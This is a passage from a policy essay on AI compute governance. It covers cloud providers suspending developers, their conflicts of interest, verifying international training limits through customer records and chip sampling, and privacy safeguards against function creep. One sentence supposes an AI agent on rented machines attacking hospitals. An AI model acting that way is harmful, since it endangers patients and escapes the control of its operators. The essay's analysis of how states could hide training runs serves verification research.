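A provider can stop a training run in minutes, and the developer has a strong reason to fix the problem because every idle day costs it money and puts it further behind its competitors. This gives withholding compute an advantage over fines, especially against a foreign developer that might never pay one.

The leverage from withholding compute depends on how much rented compute the developer still needs. It is greatest in the middle of a large training run and falls once the model is finished, because running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model. If the developer has published the parameters, other people can run the model on their own machines even after the developer's account is suspended. Suspending a cloud account also doesn't stop a developer that has its own data centre, so the regulator would need the power to order that developer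 directly to stop.

Heim and colleagues also argue that several countries would need to adopt such a scheme, or development might move to where oversight is weakest. Moving the largest runs is difficult at present because few sites have tens of thousands of spare chips. A developer that needs only 3,000 chips would have many more places to go.

### Providers with a stake in the customer

Many of the companies that would have to enforce a suspension either compete with the developer or own part of it. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent out chips and build their own models. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic and supply it with compute.

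A provider that owns part of its customer has good reason to overlook a breach. Suppose it holds 10 per cent of a developer worth $100 billion, and a suspension would reduce the developer's value by 5 per cent. The provider would lose $500 million on its shares, more than three times the rent for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A provider that competes with its customer is tempted to suspend it too readily, because delaying a rival's model by two months could be worth more than the lost rent.

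Amazon's part in the June case shows how hard it can be to tell these motives apart. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Wheatley, that Amazon's chief executive personally called the Treasury Secretary about findings by Amazon researchers. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with chips, resells its models and competes with it. It stood to lose money from the shutdown, which suggests that its concern was sincere. But if a provider in that position had suspended Anthropic on its own authority, nobody outside the company could have been sure why.

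Heim and colleagues acknowledge that American and British competition authorities were investigating ties between AI developers and cloud companies in 2024. They expect oversight through providers to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would cover few providers and only very large customers. That is reassuring for the wider cloud market but not for frontier AI, because those customers are the most likely to compete with their providers.

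An order that names the developer removes most of the risk that a cloud provider will favour companies it partly owns over rivals, because the regulator decides who loses access and the provider only carries out the decision. The provider could still delay, or interpret an order more broadly against a rival than against a company it partly owns, so an independent auditor should compare how it treats each.

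The best argument for leaving providers some discretion is that they may notice an emergency first. If an AI agent on rented machines starts attacking hospitals, the provider shouldn't have to wait for a regulator before suspending the account. Cloud contracts normally already let providers suspend accounts for abuse. A law could preserve this power for obvious emergencies but require the provider to tell the regulator at once. The suspension would end after, say, 72 hours unless the regulator confirmed it.

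### When refusal is the safest choice

When a private company can be penalised for its customers' conduct, it may drop customers it considers risky, as banks have done. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. The next year, Barclays told many of the firms that send migrants' money home that it would close their accounts. These included Dahabshiil, the largest money-transfer business serving Somalia, where many families relied on such payments. Barclays no longer thought the account was worth the risk, and it didn't have to show that Dahabshiil had broken the law. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction by arguing that Barclays had abused a dominant market position, and the two later settled.

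A compute provider would face the same calculation. Suppose it makes a 20 per cent profit on its contracts and would owe a $50 million fine if a customer turned out to have broken a safety duty:

| Contract | Provider's profit | Chance of a breach at which refusing becomes the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| $14 million | $2.8 million | 5.6% |
| $140 million | $28 million | 56% |

The provider would refuse a small developer on slight suspicion but keep a large one that was more likely than not to be breaking the rules. This is the wrong way round for safety, since the larger developer can train the more powerful model. Refusing small developers would also make it harder for new companies to compete. Chip sellers already behave similarly under the export rules, refusing cloud companies that serve any Chinese customers.

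Fines that rise with the value of the contract would remove the advantage for large customers. Fines as small as SB 1047's would not push providers to refuse customers unnecessarily, but they would give providers little reason to check anyone carefully. It would be better to penalise providers heavily for failing to look up a customer or ignoring an order, and not at all for a customer's hidden breach if they had looked the customer up properly and followed any orders. A provider could then serve a new developer without guessing how safe the developer's work was.

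Providers would probably still refuse some developers they were allowed to serve. A provider might avoid any developer that had ever been suspended, even one that had won its appeal, because another suspension could leave thousands of chips idle. The law could forbid providers to refuse a customer for that reason, but they could easily give a different one. Compensating providers for idle chips when a suspension turns out to be wrongful would do more to keep such developers in business, and it would give the regulator a reason to check its evidence before ordering a suspension.

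## Using customer records to verify international limits on training

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would allow a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Each government would want to verify that the other was complying, and compute providers' records would be an obvious thing to check. A regulator can partly trust the records of providers in its own country because it can punish those that lie. Under a treaty, though, the other government may itself be hiding a training run, and it can order its providers to falsify their records.

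A government that wanted to hide a training run could have a provider bill the chips to an invented customer, have the developer file a matching declaration and have the power company adjust its readings. Inspectors who compared the developer's report with the provider's would then find no discrepancy. An employee who told foreign inspectors the truth might go to prison for espionage.

Customer records are evidence only to the extent that sources outside the government's control support them. Sales records from a chipmaker in another country can confirm that a data centre bought the chips it declares. Satellites can confirm that the building exists and gives off heat, but neither source shows who used the chips or what for.

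Customer records are most credible when the cloud provider and the customer are from different countries. If Tencent rents chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, an American company holds the billing records of a Chinese customer, and the Chinese government can't order Oracle to change them. But these records don't cover training inside China, and US export controls are making such rentals rarer.

### From declaration to inspection

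Researchers have borrowed much of their approach to verification from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between verifying that a country's declarations are correct and verifying that they are complete. A declaration is incorrect if it says a chip was forecasting the weather when it was actually training a model, and incomplete if it leaves the chip out.

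With customer records added, the procedure that emerges from this research would run as follows:

1. Each country declares its AI chips, with their serial numbers, owners and locations.
2. It declares every large job, with the dates, the chips and the customer.
3. Inspectors add up the declared jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done.
4. They examine a random sample of chips and jobs.
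5. If something looks wrong, they demand to visit a site at short notice.

Even an honest government would need customer records to declare the large computing jobs run in its country. If a treaty took effect tomorrow, the US government couldn't list them all, because no rule requires providers to report them.

Customers' names also matter when a developer splits a training run between countries, as they do when it splits one between providers. Inspectors could add the parts together only if they recognised the same customer, or the same owner, in both countries' declarations.

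Short-notice visits have a precedent in chemical weapons control, where inspectors can make "challenge inspections" if they suspect a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites this example and New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty that provided for 18 inspections a year. Eighteen visits would cover only a small share of the sites in a country with hundreds of data centres, so inspectors would need the declarations to choose where to go.

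### What the proposals ask of providers

None of the best-known proposals depends mainly on customer records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system based on chips. An international group would monitor the factories that make advanced chips, track each chip to its buyer and keep a directory of the buyers. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a hash of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the owner to explain them.

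The explanation would be a "training transcript", which contains the run's settings, its data in the order it was used, and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would choose two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and check whether the result was close to the second copy. They wouldn't have to repeat the whole run, which would cost as much as the original.

Shavit's directory lists who owns each chip but not who rents it. A cloud provider would still need customer records, because only the customer would have the training transcript. When an inspector picked a chip, the provider would have to know who was using it on the day the chip saved the hash.

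The system has some large gaps. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the transcript check, and Shavit leaves a secure version to future work. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The chip's software also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so inspectors would have to exempt some chips.

Shavit also considers a government that forces several companies to contribute a few chips each to one secret run. Inspectors would have to treat all the companies as one, which means checking many more chips. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. This assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90 per cent chance of detection within 30 days of the run's end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this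 would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With 30 million chips it would take about 700, but raising the training limit to 10^26 FLOP would bring that down to 70.

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, including satellite images, customs data, whistleblowers and site inspections, but not customer records. The closest method is financial intelligence, in which banks would flag large purchases of AI hardware, though the researchers expect cheaters to use shell companies to avoid detection. They also warn that a developer could move its work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer. Customer records could help detect this, since a provider's usage data would show a very large job however the customer described itself.

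*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments can't yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme it describes would put special-purpose verification hardware into data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked and trusted. The report considers monitoring from outside to be of limited use because one country can't reliably get detailed knowledge of another's computing. It also assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of speed. If that happens, a treaty that ignored small providers would be easy to evade.

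Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready yet. Countries would probably find inspections harder to accept than sharing customer records.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further than a limit on training. Its members would promise never to develop superintelligence, though some AI infrastructure could continue under international supervision. Only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This restriction would give providers a reason to identify customers, because a data centre in a member country could otherwise rent its chips to a company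 from a country that hadn't joined.

### A gap of 3 per cent

Suppose a country declares chips equivalent to 500,000 H100s. In a year, they provide 4.38 billion chip-hours. Providers' records match 97 per cent of these hours to a customer's job or to logged downtime. The remaining 3 per cent is 131 million chip-hours, equivalent to 15,000 chips running all year. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform:

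15,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP

The country could therefore have trained a model with nearly twice the permitted compute in the hours its records don't explain. The same percentage would matter much less in a country with fewer chips:

| Declared chips (H100-equivalents) | Training possible in 3% of a year's capacity | Unexplained share that would be enough for a 10^26 run |
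|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 16% |
| 500,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.6% |
| 5 million | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.16% |

A treaty should therefore set the permitted gap as a fixed number of chip-hours. For a training limit of 10^26 FLOP, the gap would have to be below 70 million chip-hours, however many chips the country had.

Hardware failures could use up part of that allowance. If a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 30 minutes, 500,000 chips would have about 87,600 failures a year. If each failure took an eight-chip server out of service for a day, the lost time would come to 17 million chip-hours, or 0.4 per cent of capacity. A country could log each repair to keep those hours out of the gap, but it could also falsely log chips as under repair while it trained a model on them.

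How much a gap matters also depends on when and where the unexplained hours fall. If every chip has 43 unexplained minutes a day at random times, nobody could use that time to train a large model. But 15,000 chips at one site whose use is unexplained all year may well be a secret training cluster. Inspectors would need records for each site and day to tell these cases apart.

If those 15,000 chips are on the country's list, random sampling would find them easily. Each chip an inspector picks has a 3 per cent chance of being one of them, so a sample of 76 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 152 has a 99 per cent chance. Sampling works only if each chip keeps a log that the country can't fake. The country could also hide the whole run under an exemption, perhaps for scientific research, if the exemption covered 3 per cent of the chips.

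Sampling from the list can't find undeclared chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, 15,000 undeclared H100s would draw about 21 megawatts. Many factories use that much, and Wasil and colleagues warn that rough measurements of electricity use may reveal only large violations. Counting chips as they leave the factory is the better defence, though it would miss any that a country acquired before the count began.

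The calculation also assumes that the other 97 per cent of the records are true. A government that controls its providers can record a secret training run as the work of a weather service or a shipping company, leaving no hours unexplained. Inspectors would therefore also have to test some of the explained hours, by asking for the transcript of a declared job or checking whether the customer exists.

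An annual comparison could also come too late. The 15,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP after 195 days, and the developer could copy the model elsewhere before anyone added up the year's records. A quarterly comparison would reveal the gap when the run was a little under halfway to the limit. But if the government used 100,000 of its declared chips, the run could pass the limit in 29 days. Shavit suggests that inspectors aim to detect runs at a fraction of the limit, and sample chips continuously, so that they catch a run before it reaches the limit.

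### Unexplained gaps in nuclear accounting

The IAEA has dealt with unexplained gaps in nuclear material accounts for decades. A nuclear plant measures the material it had at the start of a period, adds what it received, subtracts what it shipped and compares the result with what it has at the end. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, the figure is almost never zero, because the measurements are imprecise and some plutonium sticks to the equipment.

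Inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain the difference. Their benchmark for an amount that would matter is 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country might need for its first bomb. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms, ten times the benchmark.

In 2003, Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years. The shortfall was about 3 per cent of the total and, in theory, enough for 25 bombs. Officials later attributed most of it to plutonium in the plant's waste and to overestimates of how much the spent fuel had contained. The shortfall didn't lead to a finding that Japan had diverted plutonium.

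The IAEA can tolerate such gaps because it supplements accounts with cameras and, as Wasil and colleagues describe, numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the agency's tools might carry over to AI. Cameras in data centres and seals on servers would be relatively simple additions to customer records, and a government couldn't defeat them just by ordering a provider to change those records.

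Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each has a serial number and, unlike plutonium, can't stick to the inside of a pipe. A treaty could therefore require an explanation for every missing chip and allow a margin of error only for chip-hours. But chip-hours are harder to check afterwards. Officials at Tokai could still measure plutonium in the waste years later, whereas a chip-hour leaves only logs and whatever the customer saved. A secret training run produces a file that someone can carry out of the building on a few drives.

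### What inspectors would learn

A complete set of records would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. It could show which companies were expanding, how much each developer spent on training and which ministries had started renting chips. Inspectors who checked the records would learn still more:

| Evidence | What a rival could learn | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chip directory | Where the military and intelligence agencies keep their chips | Inspect sampled chips at a neutral site |
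| Customer register | Which companies and agencies are expanding | Use codes in place of names until an inspector questions an entry |
| Training transcript | The data, the settings and the model itself | Give inspectors only hashes, and check the contents on machines both sides trust |
| Site visit | The building's layout and security, and perhaps the work in progress | Limit access to what inspectors need to rule out a forbidden run |

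Shavit proposes a neutral inspection site where a country would send the servers after removing sensitive parts such as storage. The country would load the real training transcript onto trusted machines with no connection to the outside world. These machines would confirm that the transcript matched the hashes and repeat parts of the training, and the inspectors would learn only the results. Wasil and colleagues propose giving visiting inspectors limited access.

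Replacing customers' names with codes would be the simplest of these protections. Each customer would need the same code at every provider so that inspectors could add up its jobs. But if the government under inspection assigned the codes, it could hide a developer's total by giving that developer several codes. Inspectors could reduce this risk by asking to see the names and ownership documents behind a random selection of codes.

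Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. Shavit warns that a chipmaker could work with a chip's owner to build in a way to switch off the logs. China would have reason to worry about this with Nvidia's chips, and the United States with Huawei's. Shavit suggests publishing the designs of the security components so that other countries can look for hidden weaknesses.

Governments will be most reluctant to open military work to inspection. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may have to cover some of these uses anyway. They call the conflict between proving compliance and keeping secrets the central political challenge for some agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme reasonable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets. Customer records fall between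 the two in sensitivity, since most describe ordinary businesses but a few could reveal a weapons programme.

Harack and colleagues advise countries to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors don't have to enter a military base to check a data centre. This would be cheap for new buildings but not for existing ones.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they haven't announced any plan to limit training or to exchange compute records. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent*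 (2026) gives the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Compute records appear in neither his list nor Xinhua's announcement. A week later, the governments still hadn't said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

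Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

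That agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, countries will have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI weapons, but they are much more optimistic about verifying rules for data centres. The two presidents' understanding therefore covers a subject that is especially hard to verify and leaves out rules for data centres, where compute records could help.

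The United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the countries might arrange to notify each other of incidents but didn't expect them to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

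Some people outside government want to develop verification tools before there is a treaty. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo argues that verification technology would let the US and China pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other. The piece focuses on technical tools, not customer records. Developing the tools early makes sense because the chips that countries install in the next few years may still be running when a treaty takes effect.

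The incident channel may give the two countries a reason to use customer records sooner. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. Those reports wouldn't cover an attack by an outsider using a rented American server. If China warned of such an attack, American officials would have to ask the provider which customer was renting the server.

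## Keeping customer records from being put to other uses

A record of who rented 15,000 chips would help a treaty inspector, but it would also interest tax officials, immigration officers and spies. Using it for their work would be function creep, which means using data or powers for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting or granting them. The new use may be good, but the objection is that lawmakers had a different one in mind when they decided the records were worth the cost and intrusion, and customers handed over their details on the same understanding.

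### How a second use begins

Function creep can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose Congress makes compute providers report large rentals so that the government gets early notice of training runs, and an agency puts the reports in one database. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud and hosting companies, one member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and upwards of $1 million to set up an identification programme. If 100 providers each spent $1 million, the benefits of early notice would have to justify $100 million in spending. Once the database existed, a tax official could use it to check companies' claims for research credits with an afternoon's work, so that use would need much less justification.

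The tax official would also need legal authority, but a law that let the agency share its records for any lawful government purpose would provide that authority without a new vote. Nobody would be well placed to refuse the request, because the agency that holds the database may want a favour in return, the provider no longer controls the records, and the customer doesn't know that anyone has asked for them.

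### Hackers, AI developers and chip exports

US officials have justified checks on cloud customers in three ways since 2021:

| Step | Purpose | Who decided | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2021 | Tracing foreign hackers | The president, under emergency powers | Later in 2021, before any duty applied |
| Executive order of October 2023 and proposed rule of January 2024 | Finding foreign customers who train large AI models | The president, then the Commerce Department | Until 29 April 2024, before any duty applied |
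| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Keeping restricted-country companies from using advanced chips abroad | BIS, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council | Until 19 January 2027, after the duty began |

Congress didn't vote on any of them.

The 2024 proposal comes closest to function creep, because it would have used an emergency about hacking to support a register of foreign AI developers. The 2021 order relied on a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The Department of Commerce (2024) combined the hacking and AI rules in one proposal, and made the AI part fit the emergency by covering models that could be used in "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Its definition of that activity included spreading disinformation. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, replied that almost any model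 that generates text or images could spread disinformation, and that it was unclear which large models the rule would exclude.

Still, the department proposed the change publicly, asked for comments and never finalised the rule. It is unclear whether the comments or the change of president stopped it. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, had asked the department to split the proposal in two, which would have required the department to justify each purpose separately.

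The 2026 rule doesn't reuse records from the 2021 scheme, because providers never had to collect them. Its purpose, enforcing existing chip restrictions, is also old. But the rule changes how far BIS's power reaches. The agency's earlier guidance, issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, left cloud computing outside the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If WilmerHale's doubts about BIS's authority are justified, the agency has used a power over goods to regulate a service, which is function creep in a legal power; otherwise, it is only enforcing the controls it already had.

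It is a weakness that data centres had to start complying while BIS was still collecting comments. They will now build files on who owns each customer, the first large collection of records in this field that another agency might want to use.

### Fifty years of bank reports

US bank reporting shows how far the collection of customer records can expand. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to obtain records for criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. In 1992, it authorised suspicious-activity reports, which require banks to judge their customers' behaviour as well as report large cash transactions. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress added intelligence work against international terrorism to the act's purposes, and in January 2021 it added national security in general. In the 2023 financial year, the Treasury's financial-crime unit received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity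 reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions, or about 70,000 a day in total.

Congress debated and passed each new purpose, so most of this growth is function creep only in the loosest sense. The cash threshold is a better example, because nobody voted for the growth it caused. It has been $10,000 since 1972, and would have passed $75,000 by 2025 if it had kept pace with inflation. The rule therefore now covers many transactions that would have fallen below the threshold at 1972 prices.

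The Treasury can also lower the threshold by order, so the threshold gives small customers little protection. In March 2025 it cut the figure from $10,000 to $200 for cheque-cashing and money-transfer businesses in 30 postal areas near the Mexican border, to combat drug cartels. Several businesses sued, and in September the Treasury raised the figure to $1,000.

A government can also reduce what it collects. In the same month as the border order, the Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners.

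### India's order of 2022

In April 2022 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address, to keep records on their customers. It gave cybersecurity as the reason. The records had to include each customer's verified name and address, ownership, rental dates, assigned internet addresses and purpose for renting. Companies had to keep them for at least five years after the customer left. Researchers later proposed collecting similar information for AI.

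Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN, Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton, responded by removing their servers from India, while the large cloud companies stayed. ExpressVPN kept offering Indian internet addresses from machines in Singapore and Britain, so its customers hardly noticed the change.

Because of the order, India lost oversight of the companies whose customers most wanted privacy, while companies with expensive buildings and local business customers accepted it. A provider with 29,000 H100s in Virginia can't move them to Singapore to avoid paperwork, so a duty limited to large AI rentals should drive away less business. A duty that covered every small server would be much more like India's.

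### Data centres and foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies compel American service providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. In 2022 the court that supervises the programme ruled that one company didn't meet the law's definition of a provider, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The courts kept the company's name secret, but the press reported that it ran data centres for cloud computing.

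Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to cover any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Senator Ron Wyden and civil-liberties groups warned that this could include ordinary landlords and office cleaners. The Justice Department promised to apply the change only to the kind of company in the court case, but Congress didn't put the promise into the act.

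A data centre that rents chips to a foreign AI developer probably fits the new definition. An intelligence agency could then use customer records to find out which data centre to approach and which of its customers were foreign, though the records were not collected for that purpose. Messages between the developer's engineers plainly count as communications, but a model's parameters may not, so it is less certain how much the agency could get.

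### The objections of 2024

Most of the privacy objections to the Commerce Department's proposal came from the difficulty of telling foreigners from Americans. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that an American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship or permanent residence, because foreigners can get one too. That leaves passports, green cards and possibly birth certificates. Providers that expect an audit will want to keep copies, so a rule aimed at foreign hackers could lead them to store scans of millions of American passports.

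The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also expected providers to end up verifying everyone, and feared that the definition of infrastructure was loose enough to include blog hosting and VPNs. People under repressive governments rely on such services for their safety, and would have to give their names or lose access.

The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human-rights groups, warned in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that stored customer data would attract government orders and hackers, a serious problem for a rule meant to reduce hacking. Voci added the commercial worry that European regulators might see a new American duty to collect Europeans' data as a reason to challenge the current agreement on sending it to the United States. The EU's highest court had already struck down an earlier agreement.

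The objections about cost are stronger for some customers than for others. Commerce had estimated that each customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition disputed this, citing a survey of global banks in which a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The bank figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking a hobbyist, but they may be a fair guide for a company that rents thousands of chips through several subsidiaries. Renting the compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, and $4,500 is 0.003 per cent of that. For someone who rents a server at $20 a month, even $39 is about two months' bills.

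### What the Constitution would protect

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) examines how far the US government could go in making providers report on their customers. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, but only by the government and those acting for it. Courts have decided whether technology companies are acting for the government in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires platforms to report such images when they find them, but several appeals courts have held that a platform that chooses to search for them isn't a government agent.

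Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would have passed the same test, because it required providers to report training runs they knew about but didn't make them look for any. A rule that ordered providers to search customers' training data would be much less likely to pass. The big cloud companies don't search this data for their own purposes, and they sell services designed to make such searches impossible.

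Even if the provider is acting for the government, a customer's records are protected only if the customer has a reasonable expectation of privacy in them. Since *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court allowed police to collect the numbers a suspect had dialled, people have generally had no such expectation in business records they create by using a company's service. Lu concludes that this probably leaves usage logs and the amount of compute a customer bought unprotected, but that encrypted files are probably protected. Courts haven't settled the question for data stored in the cloud.

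That distinction may be less clear than it seems. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected months of mobile-phone location data because of how much it revealed about a person's life, even though it too consisted of a company's business records. Years of log-in times and addresses for a named engineer might be similarly revealing, though chip-hours are not.

The First Amendment limits what the government can force companies to say. Lu expects courts to accept reports of plain facts, such as a customer's name or the length of a training run, but to look harder at a duty to judge whether a model could be used for cyberattacks, which is partly a matter of opinion. An order to write software that breaks a provider's own encryption would probably be compelled speech. This last argument is the weakest, because many courts protect only code that expresses ideas, not code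 that performs a function. The FBI also dropped its best-known attempt to make a company write such software, against Apple in 2016, before the courts resolved the question.

If Lu is right, the Constitution protects the content of a customer's computing job well, but gives very little protection to the records that identification rules would mostly collect. It protects the customers covered by the 2024 proposal even less, because US courts generally hold that foreigners abroad with no substantial connection to the country can't invoke the Fourth Amendment.

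An ordinary statute may protect these records better. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving customer details to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with exceptions such as emergencies. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that Commerce's proposed training reports would have forced providers to break this law by disclosing names, addresses and payment details without a subpoena. It drew on an article in which a former top lawyer for US intelligence and a former Google security official had raised the same problem.

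This seems right for a rule that an agency makes under general emergency powers. Congress, however, could write an exception into the act. A regulator that didn't want to wait for that could ask the developer to report its own training runs, because the act restricts only what the provider discloses.

### What large customers' records reveal

Supporters of identification can reply that most of these objections concern small customers. Renting 7 million H100-hours, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP, costs about $14 million, so the customer is almost certainly a company. A billing-level record would contain its name, its parent company, the type of chip, the hours and the dates. If 50 customers exceeded the threshold and each record named 20 owners, directors and contacts, the register would name 1,000 people, many of whom already appear in public company registers. By contrast, Commerce's high-end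 estimates for its 2024 proposal imply more than 1.8 million new accounts a year, from 1,837 providers with 1,000 each. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the true number would be far higher.

This is a good argument, and it resolves most of the worries about journalists, dissidents and hobbyists, but it doesn't cover the companies' own interests. A government that disliked a developer could use the register to find out which providers the developer depended on, then press them to drop it as a customer. The argument also doesn't justify collecting everything about a large customer, because an agency that wants early notice of a training run doesn't need to know when or where each engineer logged in.

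The argument also assumes that the rule will keep covering only very large customers and collecting only billing-level facts. That will depend on what the law says about changing the rule.

### Seven safeguards

**Purpose limits in statute** stop officials from reading new uses into vague wording. The law would list the permitted uses, forbid all others and make it an offence to search the records for anything else. It should also bar prosecutors from using evidence obtained in breach of the list, because otherwise officials could still benefit from the breach. US census law has long had limits like these, and an employee who discloses a person's answers can go to prison. But Congress can lift such limits. It suspended the census protection in 1942, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington.

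**High thresholds** keep private individuals out of the register. Bank reporting shows that inflation can erode a threshold and an agency can cut it. A threshold in FLOP would erode faster than one in dollars. If the price of compute halves every two years, a run that costs $14 million today will cost about $440,000 in ten years, and the rule will cover university departments. Congress could apply the rule only to customers who exceed both an amount of compute and an annual spending figure linked to inflation, and let the agency raise these thresholds but not lower them.

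**Short retention** prevents uses that nobody has thought of yet and limits what a thief can steal. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted providers to destroy proof of citizenship promptly after checking it, though they could keep a note that someone had inspected a passport on a certain date. When the retention period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Under the 2024 proposal, the two-year period started when the account was closed or last used. If a customer opened an account in 2027 and closed it in 2037, log-in records from 2027 would have stayed on file until 2039. Counting from each log-in would avoid this.

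**Court orders** prevent officials from browsing customer records. They make little sense for the agency that receives routine reports, which would need an order for every report. They suit other agencies, such as the tax authority or the police, which would have to name the customer and persuade a judge that the record mattered to a particular case. The protection depends on what the judge reviews. Under Section 702, for example, the court approves the government's general procedures each year and never sees most of the individual targets.

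Separate custody would make it harder for the agency to search customer records for other purposes. Providers could hold the names while the agency held only chip-hours and customer codes like those suggested for treaty inspections. The agency would ask for a name only when a customer's total chip-hours justified it. Custody also matters under the November 2026 rule, because a server maker that keeps records of data centres' customer checks could learn who rents from its buyers. That information would be valuable if the server maker also had a stake in a rival data centre. An independent auditor could hold those files instead.

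The handling of American phone records shows that separate custody offers limited protection. In 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of call records. The phone companies kept the records instead and had to search them when a court approved a request. The agency still received 534 million call records in 2017 while pursuing 40 targets. It later found that the companies had sent it data it had no right to receive, and by 2019 it had stopped using the system.

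**Public reporting** prevents a register from growing unnoticed. The public knows the figure of 534 million because the law required the government to publish it. The agency holding compute records could publish how many customers were on the register, which other agencies had requested records and why, and how many requests it had refused. A year with no refusals would suggest that nobody was checking the requests. An independent inspector should be able to audit the searches behind these figures, but would need protection from government interference. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism programmes, which left it without a quorum.

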